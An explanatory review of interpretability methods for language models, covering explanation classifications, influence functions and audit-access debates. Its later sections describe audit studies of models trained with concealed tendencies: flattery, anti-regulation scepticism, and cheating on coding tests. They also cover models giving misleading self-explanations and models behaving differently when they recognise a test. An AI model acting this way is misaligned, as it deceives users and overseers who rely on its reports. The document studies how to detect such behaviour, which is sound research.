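People often generalise informally from a few explanations. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier for which "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 in one review, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even more positive words, such as "flawless", scored at least that high only 3.1% of the time, although it would be natural to expect them to do so. A range containing 90% of their scores had to run from −0.01 to 1, which rules out little except clearly negative scores.

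The researchers also tried three ways of turning a few explanations into rules about positive words and about common words such as "the". Only one of the rules made from ten randomly chosen explanations was right more than 80% of the time on new reviews.

They did better with nine rules based on 300 reviews. These rules were right for 89% of the words in new reviews, but the ranges they predicted were so wide that a score picked at random would have fallen within them about 74% of the time. The large sample made the claims more reliable, but the model's use of individual words was still hard to summarise.

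The number of explanations needed depends on the claim. One faithful explanation is enough to show that a classifier sometimes relies on "Posting", a word from the headers of newsgroup posts. Showing how often it does so requires explaining a representative sample of instances.

### SP-LIME: choosing explanations instead of averaging them

SP-LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016 for selecting a varied set of LIME explanations, is an early alternative to averaging. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of word j's LIME score in text i, ignoring its sign. The importance of the word is

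Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

and the coverage of a set of texts V is the total importance of all the words that have a nonzero score in at least one of them:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × [1 if Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V, otherwise 0].

The software starts with the text that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the text that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number of explanations the person is willing to read. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

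SP-LIME can miss a change in a word's effect because coverage depends on whether the word has appeared, not on how its score varies. Suppose the reviews in the toy model are "good", "not" and "not good", with the LIME scores from the earlier example for "not good" (−0.4 for "good" and −3.4 for "not"). SP-LIME would choose "not good" first because it covers both words. Neither of the other reviews would then add any coverage, so there would be no basis for also choosing the review "good", which would show that the word has a score of +2 on its own.

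SP-LIME did help people in the original experiments. In one, they compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" with an improved version, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words from the data. The original's accuracy fell from 94.0% on newsgroup posts to 57.3% on websites about Christianity and atheism, while the improved version scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Each person saw explanations of six texts, with six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. There were 100 people in each condition, and they chose correctly much more often when SP-LIME had selected the texts than when the texts were chosen at random.

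In another experiment, people with no expertise in machine learning read ten explanations at a time and marked words the original classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were more accurate on the websites. They improved more when SP-LIME selected the explanations than when the selection was random, and people removed more words (an average of 200, compared with 157).

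Both experiments used classifiers much simpler than today's language models, and the participants only had to recognise words that were obviously irrelevant to religion. They didn't have to judge how often the classifier used each word. Zhou and colleagues later tested SP-LIME's selections for that purpose. With ten explanations, the selected texts contained 49% of the words in new reviews, compared with 41% for random texts. But predictions about common words, based on the range of scores in the ten texts, were right 72% of the time with SP-LIME and 84% with random selection, because a varied sample contains too many unusual cases to be representative.

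### The interpretability illusion

A sample can represent one dataset well and still be misleading about the model. For example, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on four datasets and looked at the ten sentences in each that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer.

In text from the question-and-answer site Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one collection of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections could have given the neuron a convincing but wrong label.

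This neuron was typical. Two people looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, so finding a pattern is little evidence that a neuron has a particular role.

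Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. A neuron's top ten sentences in one collection therefore tend to resemble each other, whatever the neuron does. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the theme of the top sentences differs between collections.

Some patterns did hold more widely. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23–30% of word-neuron pairs in any single collection but only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

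More recent research has found similar problems in other models. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature whose published examples didn't include the programming keyword "endforeach". When the researchers tried many tokens in six short templates, this keyword activated the feature most strongly overall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends either choosing the dataset carefully or checking explanations on several datasets. *NeuronScope* (2026) draws its examples from chatbot conversations and web pages, and allows for several concepts per neuron.

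Different results on different datasets don't always mean that the model works differently on them, though. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when Gemma 3 4B would answer questions incorrectly. Each probe could use any of 348,160 neurons, but training favoured using as few as possible. The probes for three sets of questions used 10, 8 and 4 neurons, and no neuron was used by all three probes.

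Yet each probe also worked to some extent on the other two sets, ranking an incorrect answer as more suspicious than a correct one 63% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons the probes hadn't selected, so the choice between them was partly arbitrary. Although the selected neurons differed between datasets, they carried much of the same information. The score at which a probe flags an answer might still need to be adjusted for a new dataset, since two of the six transfers did no better than guessing at the original setting.

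### When a dataset rule explains one case

A true statement about a dataset can be wrong about one of its members. In the shop example, "good" raises the score of 90% of the reviews that contain it, but "not good" is one of the exceptions, so this pattern doesn't explain its score. The rule "reviews that contain 'not' are negative" has no exceptions in the toy model, and it explains why "not good" is negative.

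A rule can have no exceptions and still fail to explain a label. If "refund" appeared in exactly the same reviews as "not", a rule about "refund" would be just as accurate, but deleting "refund" from the review in question would show that it doesn't explain the label.

The same check works for rules that hold only most of the time. In the CheckList experiment, a BERT model usually failed on sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is". To find out whether the job contributed to one mistake, a tester could change "doctor" to "secretary" in that sentence and see whether the model then answers correctly.

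Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a particular prediction, and vice versa. They also write that an explanation faithful to the whole model would be faithful locally. That is true if the explanation matches the model everywhere, but not if it only matches well on average. For example, the linear surrogate for the shop's reviews gives "not good" a score of −0.15 instead of −1.5.

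Søgaard goes further and writes that global methods can't be applied locally. This is true of fitting, since nobody can train a useful probe on one sentence. But the fitted result can help explain a single case if someone checks that it applies there.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes a way to make this check with circuits. The researchers averaged attributions over problems such as "44 + 22 =" and kept the top 1% of neurons as the circuit for arithmetic with numerals. For each problem written in words, they added up the attributions of those neurons to measure how much the model relied on the circuit. The model almost never answered correctly when this total was low, and its accuracy rose with the total. The circuit therefore explains some answers better than others, and the total helps to identify which.

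How well a circuit describes single cases also depends on the size of its parts. When Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole small networks, the circuit for a task typically contained 88.6% of the parts that mattered most for any one example, compared with only 3.9% when they used individual neurons. But the larger parts were less informative about the task. With the same attribution method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit.

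## Methods that are hard to place, and other ways of classifying them

Researchers can use a circuit they found by averaging over many arithmetic problems to help explain a single answer. Training-data attribution also connects a single output to a large dataset, the examples the model learned from. Researchers disagree about whether this method and several others are local or global.

### Influence functions and TracIn

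Suppose a sentiment model labels "not good" positive, and its developer wants to know which training examples led to the mistake. The developer could test this directly by removing one example at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the output changes, but a million examples would require a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the results without retraining.

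Their method uses the loss, L, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible. Leaving out a training example z would change the loss on a new input x by roughly

(1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(x) list how the losses on z and x respond to a small change in each weight. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A training example therefore has a large influence if its loss and the new input's loss depend on the same weights, and if changing those weights raises the average training loss only slightly.

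A model with one weight, θ, gives every review containing "good" the score θ. The loss is half the squared difference between θ and the correct score. If 100 training reviews have an average score of 2, training sets θ to 2. If one of these reviews has a score of −8, its gradient is 2 − (−8) = 10. A new review with a correct score of 3 has a gradient of 2 − 3 = −1, and H is 1. The formula gives (1/100) × (−1) × 10 = −0.1, so removing the −8 review should reduce the loss on the new review by 0.1. Retraining without that review would reduce it by 0.096.

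The formula assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, but large language models usually violate both assumptions. For Llama 3.1 405B, H would also have 405 billion rows and as many columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

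TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process. Each time the model trains on z, the loss on x changes a little, and TracIn estimates the total change from checkpoints:

(1/b) Σₜ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(x) · ∇Lₜ(z).

The sum runs over the checkpoints t, b is the number of examples in each training step, and ηₜ is the step size. In the one-weight model, the product of the gradients at θ = 2 is −10. It is negative because training on the −8 review makes the prediction for the new review worse.

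Madsen and colleagues classify both influence functions and TracIn as local. Søgaard lists influence functions as local and TracIn as global. Singh and colleagues discuss influence functions under global explanation, as a way to understand how the training data shaped the model.

Søgaard's split is hard to defend. His own test for a global method is whether it fits something to a sample, and TracIn doesn't. He also writes, in criticising another classification, that all methods that explain a model through training examples are necessarily local.

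Both methods normally give instance explanations, because every score refers to one input x. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applied influence functions to text classifiers, makes the same point. But a developer could replace ∇L(x) with the average gradient over 1,000 test reviews. The scores would then estimate how each training example affected the average loss on those reviews. This is a dataset explanation, and closer to what Singh and colleagues have in mind. Both versions are open-box because they need gradients, and both also need the training data.

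### What influence scores find in language models

Influence scores often fail to find the training texts that people would expect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, where documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

That test couldn't show whether the models had learned the facts from those documents. To address this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models similar to GPT-2. One model in each pair learned from the full text, and the other from the same text with examples of some property removed, such as sentences like "There are few cars". They then chose test items that only the first model got right and checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed examples. They ranked each training sentence by how much more it influenced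 the correct test sentence than a nearly identical wrong one.

For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples had the right property. For questions such as "Which girls ran?", the best result was 51%, and for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", it was 30%. For facts, the best result was 35% with one collection of training text and 26% with Wikipedia.

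Many of the other highly ranked examples were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected, such as Paris but not France. A model may learn partly from such sentences, so these percentages don't measure how often the influence scores were wrong.

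The researchers also tried BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. All of its top ten results for reflexives had the right property. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports results from other benchmarks, with BM25 ahead of gradient-based methods on some and behind on others.

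BM25 doesn't explain the model, even when it finds the right texts, because it would return the same texts for any model trained on that collection, including one that had learned nothing. It is useful as a baseline, since an influence method that can't beat it may be detecting little more than shared words.

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is still to change the training data and retrain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in several studies of large language models, influence estimates can only weakly match the effects of removing examples or changing their weight. A high score is therefore a good reason to examine a training example, but weak evidence that deleting it would fix the problem.

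### TCAV, challenge datasets and LIME

TCAV learns its concept vector from a sample but can measure a model's response to the concept on a single input. In the toy sentiment model, the response to negation is −4 for a review that contains "good". Søgaard classifies the method as global because the vector comes from a sample, although he acknowledges that it can explain individual examples.

The −4 describes one review, so it is an instance explanation. A TCAV score summarises such responses over a class of inputs, so it is a dataset explanation. In the original version, the score is the share of those inputs with a positive response. Both explanations are open-box, and Søgaard's label doesn't distinguish between them.

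Sources disagree about how to classify challenge datasets. Søgaard calls them local because they involve no fitting, while Calderon and Reichart, in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, call them global because they show how a model performs on groups of inputs. Lyu and colleagues treat them as tests of what a model knows, not as explanations of its predictions. If they do count as explanations, they belong with the methods that cover whole datasets.

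Classifying methods by access to the model can also be confusing, because a method built for one model may still be black-box. Calderon and Reichart apply the term "model-specific" to a challenge dataset that researchers built from facts one particular model didn't know. The dataset suits only that model, but testing the model with it just means sending questions and reading answers.

The dispute over LIME is about whether it needs access to a dataset. Madsen and colleagues place it in their "dataset" column because, they say, it depends on the dataset as well as the model's outputs. For text, though, LIME can make all its altered copies from the one input it is explaining. Madsen and colleagues list SHAP under "black-box", even though its original form averages over other possible inputs. For text, LIME seems to belong under "black-box" and SHAP under "dataset".

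Calderon and Reichart describe both LIME and SHAP as model-specific. They use the term for any method whose training requires access to the model it explains, and LIME has to fit its linear formula to a particular model's outputs. But this access can be limited to sending the model text and reading its scores, so both methods are black-box. Both explain single instances, though SHAP may also need a sample of other inputs.

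### Models built to be interpretable

Explanations built into a model are harder to classify as open box or black box. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) describe a system that replaces the last step of a neural network with a simpler classifier. They train the network as usual and record its activations for every training example. For a new text, the simpler classifier might find the nine training examples with the most similar activations and choose the most common label among them, with those nine examples serving as the explanation.

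Su and colleagues tested this on toxic language and on logical relations between sentences. In most comparisons, the simpler classifiers performed about as well as the original networks. The difference was statistically significant in 12–27% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and in some of these the simpler classifier did better.

The explanation is completely faithful if the user sees all nine examples. Showing only some of them can mislead. For example, if five are toxic and four are harmless, the label is "toxic", but the three closest examples might all be harmless.

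Building the system requires activations, so the method is open-box. It explains single instances, since each set of examples explains one prediction. A customer can read the explanation without any access to the model, because the company can send the examples along with the label. The access axis describes the access needed to produce an explanation, which may be much more than a customer has.

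These examples explain the new classifier, not the original network. The two can give different labels, and even when they agree, the network doesn't reach its answer by comparing neighbours. An auditor who wants to know why the original network made a mistake would need another method.

### Søgaard's review of ten classifications

Søgaard examined ten published classifications of interpretability methods and argued that all were flawed. He calls a classification inconsistent if it mixes different questions, incomplete if some methods don't fit anywhere, and redundant if the answer to one question determines the answer to another.

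The survey by Zhang and colleagues divides explanations into examples, attributions, rules and "hidden semantics". Søgaard objects that hidden semantics refers to a part of the model, while examples and rules are forms that an explanation can take. Another survey, by Das and colleagues, divides methods into those that use gradients and those that alter the input. Søgaard considers this division incomplete, because some methods do neither, and redundant, because every gradient method in that survey is post hoc.

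He rejects the distinction between post hoc and intrinsic methods. He argues that "post hoc" means after the prediction for a local method, but after training for a global one. The boundary can also be unclear, since a probe trained during the last stage of the model's own training wouldn't obviously be either post hoc or intrinsic.

Six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, and the surveys classified four of them differently. Some of these differences are mild. For instance, most surveys call LIME local, while Das and colleagues call it both local and global, which is reasonable because people can combine its explanations. Six methods is also a small sample, but the differences show that people don't all use "local" and "post hoc" in the same way.

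The objection about redundancy is the weakest. If all gradient methods are post hoc, this may be a fact about current research that the classification helps people notice. Søgaard himself says that classifications help people find options nobody has considered, and an empty cell is a good place to look for one.

### Forward and backward passes

Søgaard keeps the local–global distinction but replaces the open-box/black-box distinction with one based on the direction of the calculation. A forward pass runs the model from input to output, while a backward pass starts from the output and works back through the layers, calculating gradients or relevance scores. He calls a method backward if it includes a backward pass, and forward otherwise.

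| | Forward passes only | Includes a backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box method | LIME, Anchors, challenge datasets | none |
| Open-box method | attention rollout, logit lens, probes | integrated gradients, relevance propagation, influence functions |

One cell is empty because a backward pass requires the model's internals, which black-box methods don't use. By Søgaard's standard, using both axes would therefore be partly redundant, but each axis separates methods that the other groups together.

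His axis distinguishes probes from integrated gradients, which are both open-box. This helps an outside assessor whose agreement with a developer lets them read activations but not calculate gradients. However, "forward" includes both LIME and probes, so a customer who can only send text to a model can't tell from that label which methods they can use. Classifying methods by access is usually more useful for choosing one.

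Methods are also difficult to classify by the direction of the calculation. Søgaard lists influence functions as forward, even though their formula contains two gradients. If they are backward, as his definition implies, they are an exception to his observation that local backward methods always score parts of the input, because influence functions score training examples.

He also argues that no method in one of his four categories can be equivalent to a method in another, because the categories don't overlap. But different calculations can give the same result. On the toy model, gradient times input, which is a backward method, gives the same result as leave-one-out deletion, which is a forward method.

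### What two axes can't distinguish

Integrated gradients and influence functions are both open-box methods that use backward passes to explain one prediction, but they give a developer different information. If a model labels "not good" as positive, integrated gradients might show that "good" raised the score more than "not" lowered it. Influence functions might identify a training review that says "not good" but is labeled "positive". The developer could then correct that label, which they couldn't have found from the word scores.

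Lyu and colleagues describe this as a difference in the unit of explanation, since one method scores words and the other scores training examples. They separate the unit from the form, which is how the explanation looks to a reader. Both methods have the same form, a list of scores. A natural-language autoencoder is also an open-box method that can explain a single case, but its explanations are sentences.

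Unit and form are two of the six properties in their classification. They criticise surveys that list "example-based", "local" and "global" as three kinds of explanation, because an explanation can be both local and example-based. They also point out that "saliency method" refers only to scores for parts of the input and doesn't specify how a method calculates them.

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) separates the same pair more directly. "Training-based" methods find the training examples responsible for a prediction, and "test-based" methods find the important parts of the input. "Hybrid" methods look for the training examples that made the model focus on those parts. All three groups start from a single test input, so a failure rate over a challenge dataset doesn't clearly fit any of them.

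The table compares three classifications that include the local–global distinction.

| Property | Lyu and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Calderon and Reichart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | local or global | local or global | local or global |
| Access | black-box or white-box | no separate category | model-agnostic or model-specific |
| Timing | post hoc or built-in | no separate category | post hoc or intrinsic |
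| Content | unit, such as words or examples | no separate category | mechanism, such as input to output |
| Form | scores, text, graphs | no separate category | scores, text, examples |
| Other | audience | explanations of data | whether the method is causal |

Singh and colleagues have the simplest scheme, but it partly merges scope with access. They write that global methods generally need a model's weights and don't work through a text-only service. Yet they count carefully designed tests as global methods, and these tests often require only text.

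The "mechanism" in Calderon and Reichart's scheme is the part of the system that an explanation covers. It can run from the input to the output, from the input to an activation, or from one internal component to another. This separates probes, which relate inputs to activations, from circuits, which relate components to each other, although both are open-box dataset explanations in the two-way grid.

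### Who needs which explanation

Calderon and Reichart connect these properties to the people who use explanations. The table translates some of their recommendations into the terms used here.

| User | Purpose | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | investigate an unusual error | instance |
| Developer | improve part of a model | dataset, open-box |
| Scientist | understand a broad pattern | dataset |
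| Doctor | assess a prediction about one patient | instance |
| Customer | understand a decision about them | instance |
| Regulator | check that models meet a standard | dataset, black-box |

Regulators may prefer black-box methods because they can apply the same test to every company's model. Most other users choose these methods because they lack access to the model's internals, rather than because they prefer them. Lyu and colleagues also list the audience as a property but leave it out of their comparison of methods because the audience depends on the task.

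Calderon and Reichart had a language model classify 2,009 papers on interpreting text models to see which methods people use in practice. In a manual check of 100 papers, more than 90% of its labels for each property were correct. In healthcare papers, 66.5% of explanations were local, compared with 25% in neuroscience, where researchers usually want to understand cognition in general. Papers on how a model's internal components work together were about five times as common in language-processing research as in other fields.

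These figures fit the idea that different users need different explanations, but they only show which methods researchers chose. Calderon and Reichart attribute some of the popularity of LIME and SHAP outside language processing to convenient software. The figures for access are even harder to interpret because the model-specific category can include LIME. About 80% of the papers outside language processing used model-specific methods, but this doesn't show how many researchers needed a model's internals.

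Convenience may also explain the rise of explanations that models write themselves, since anyone who can type a question can ask for one. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 outside language processing, 48.7% of those that used large language models used such explanations, compared with 6.2% of the rest. Calderon and Reichart find this rapid adoption concerning because researchers still disagree about whether these explanations are faithful.

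## Whether access to internals yields better explanations

Outside auditors usually have to negotiate for access to a model's internals, and developers worry about leaks. The negotiation is only worthwhile if auditors can learn something from open-box methods that they can't learn from black-box methods.

### The argument for open access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case for giving auditors more access. Their main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

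1. Auditors can test only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so black-box tests can show that a failure exists but not that none remain.
2. The results depend on which inputs the auditors choose, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.
3. Black-box explanations often misidentify what caused an output.
4. Open-box methods can find failures and causes that black-box methods miss.
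5. Therefore, auditors with open-box access can examine a model much more thoroughly.

Testing can't cover every input. But examining a model's internals only solves this problem if someone understands the model well enough to rule out failures on the untested inputs, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models that thoroughly.

The disputes over attention weights and natural-language autoencoders show that open-box explanations can be just as misleading as black-box ones. The unreliability of black-box explanations is therefore not enough to show that access to internals yields better explanations, and a comparison has to consider the errors of both.

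Casper and colleagues' strongest evidence for the fourth premise is about finding inputs that make a model fail. Gradients show which changes to an input are worth trying, so searching with them takes far less guesswork. This is a good reason to give auditors access, but finding a failure doesn't explain why it happens.

For explanations, they give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box tests, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike.

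That is true, but auditors would rarely get this result. A capable chatbot has to keep track of what users say about themselves, so a probe would almost certainly detect the users' politics. The auditor would then know that the model contains this information, but not whether the model uses it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It points out that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, whereas a finding about a model's internals may have no effect on its outputs. But the guarantee covers only the inputs auditors try, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. The paper's position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who regard open access as necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

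### More information can't hurt an ideal user

In one sense, extra access can never make explanations worse, because an ideal user would ignore anything unhelpful. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, state this precisely. Suppose a user has seen some of a model's answers, D, and the model's own explanation of them, V. The user wants to predict the model's yes-or-no answer, Y, to a new input, X. An internal tool provides an additional output, W. If Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

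0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The gain can't be negative, because the user could ignore W. It also can't exceed a limit that depends on I, the amount of information W provides about the answer to someone who already knows D, V and X.

Suppose a tester knows that only "good" and "not" matter in the toy sentiment model, and has seen the model's label for each of the four combinations. The tester can already predict every label, so I is zero and the formula can't improve their accuracy. The formula would still show how much each word changes the score, but a test of label predictions doesn't measure that.

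According to this limit, a tool output that carried only 0.005 units of information could still raise accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 units.

None of this shows that current tools help real users. A person or a language model can misread a tool's output, or spend time on it that would be better spent elsewhere. Only experiments can show whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

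### Pando: working out a rule from ten decisions

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models, all based on Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. In one of their three scenarios, a model reads a description of a car and decides whether to buy it. The description gives ten properties, such as brand, colour, price and whether the car is new or used, and each rule depends on one to four of them.

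A third of the models give accurate reasons for their decisions. Another third are not trained to explain themselves, and the rest confidently cite properties that don't affect their decisions.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions and wrote a guess at the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also received the model's own explanations or the output of one internal tool for the same ten inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were correct, averaged over the three scenarios.

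| Information in addition to the ten decisions | Accurate self-explanations | No self-explanations | Misleading self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

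When the models explained themselves accurately, their explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool. They beat RelP, a version of relevance propagation, by 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure. When the explanations were misleading, reading them was slightly worse than having no explanation, and RelP did 5.6 points better than reading them. Ordinary gradients also helped, beating the ten decisions alone by nearly 3 points whether the models' explanations were accurate or misleading. The remaining internal tools made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

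For example, the rule for one of the car models was to buy any used car. For a used 2016 BMW, RelP scored the car's condition highest, at 7.85, followed by price at 6.82, with colour last at 0.91. RelP and ordinary gradients both estimate how strongly each property affects the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, so they are likely to pick out the properties the model uses.

The logit lens mostly showed that the model was about to answer "yes", information GPT-5.1 already had. One version of the sparse-autoencoder tool listed active features with labels such as "car brands and models" and "describing condition". These features respond to the description of the car, so they would be active whether or not the rule depended on the brand or the condition.

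The same difference appeared across 80 car models. Whether a property belonged to the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in ordinary gradients. For the logit lens and the sparse-autoencoder tools, it explained about 2% or less. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which property was being scored, regardless of the rule.

To recover a rule such as "buy if the price is below $40,000", the user has to find the threshold as well as the properties that matter. For rules with four properties, RelP raised GPT-5.1's score for naming the right properties from 34 to 57 out of 100, but the accuracy of the model's predictions rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

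Part of RelP's advantage also came from GPT-5.1 using the ten decisions imperfectly. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generated 200,000 possible rules, discarded those that conflicted with the decisions and took the majority prediction of the rest. Without access to internals, it scored 78.5% on the models with misleading explanations, almost the same as RelP. The program had an unfair advantage, because Zhong and colleagues had built the form of the rules into it. RelP still led by 2.6 points on the models without explanations.

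The experiment also prevented GPT-5.1 from choosing its own test inputs, which Zhong and colleagues list as a limitation. With that choice, an auditor could take one car and change one property at a time. For the rule about used cars, only changing "used" to "new" would reverse the decision, so ten edits would be enough to find the right property. Gradients make these edits unnecessary, which matters most when tests are scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, RelP's advantage over the decisions alone grew to about 10 points where explanations were missing or misleading, and it shrank as the number of decisions increased.

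### AuditBench: discovering a general tendency

In Pando, the user knows that the answer is among ten listed properties. *AuditBench* is more open-ended, because an investigator has to discover a general tendency without knowing what to look for. The benchmark contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 tendencies that it doesn't disclose when asked. These tendencies include flattering users and expressing scepticism about proposed AI regulations.

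The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's tendency. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The success rate was 35.5% with conversation alone. The three best additional tools, all black-box, raised it to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

Internal tools helped on only some models. The 56 models fall into four groups that were trained differently. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, made little difference in another, and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the remaining two.

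However, these results don't isolate the effect of access to internals. Each of the three best tools used a second language model to write many varied inputs, on topics the investigator could suggest. Without the second model, the same black-box techniques scored about 35%, no better than conversation alone, so most of the gain came from the variety of inputs. The tools that read activations mostly used a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, and might have done better with similarly varied inputs.

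The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, also struggled to use good evidence. One model tended to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only worked for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. It also misread black-box evidence when it saw summaries of a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during conversations and mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

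In other cases, an internal tool helped a lot. In one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result earlier in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They found that internal tools consistently beat simple baselines at recovering hidden knowledge, but that the best black-box methods outperformed the internal tools.

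### CHIVE: predicting what would change a single behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that use a model's internals help explain single instances of behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. Their CHIVE procedure, which edits prompts and measures how often a behaviour occurs, supplied 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B that were known to be true or false. One claim was that renaming a function's parameters would affect how often Gemma misstated the function's range.

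A second model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also call an internal tool up to five times. The table shows how often each predictor rated a true claim as more likely than a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
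|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools considerably lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. The tools influenced the predictions, but their good and bad effects roughly cancelled out for the other two predictors.

An earlier run with the autoencoder includes examples of both. Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with MiniLM, which can't generate text. The claim was that adding a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language would change the recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor correctly predicted that the reminder wouldn't change the recommendation.

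In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

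The autoencoder made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The descriptions almost never stated a cause, but they did contain weaker clues. Another language model found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Yet adding these clues to the predictions based on the conversation improved the score by only 0.001. In Zhong and colleagues' formula, W contained information about the answer, but most of it was already in D.

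These results apply to tools that read activations, not to all open-box methods. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. They also didn't test gradients, which were the most useful internal information in Pando.

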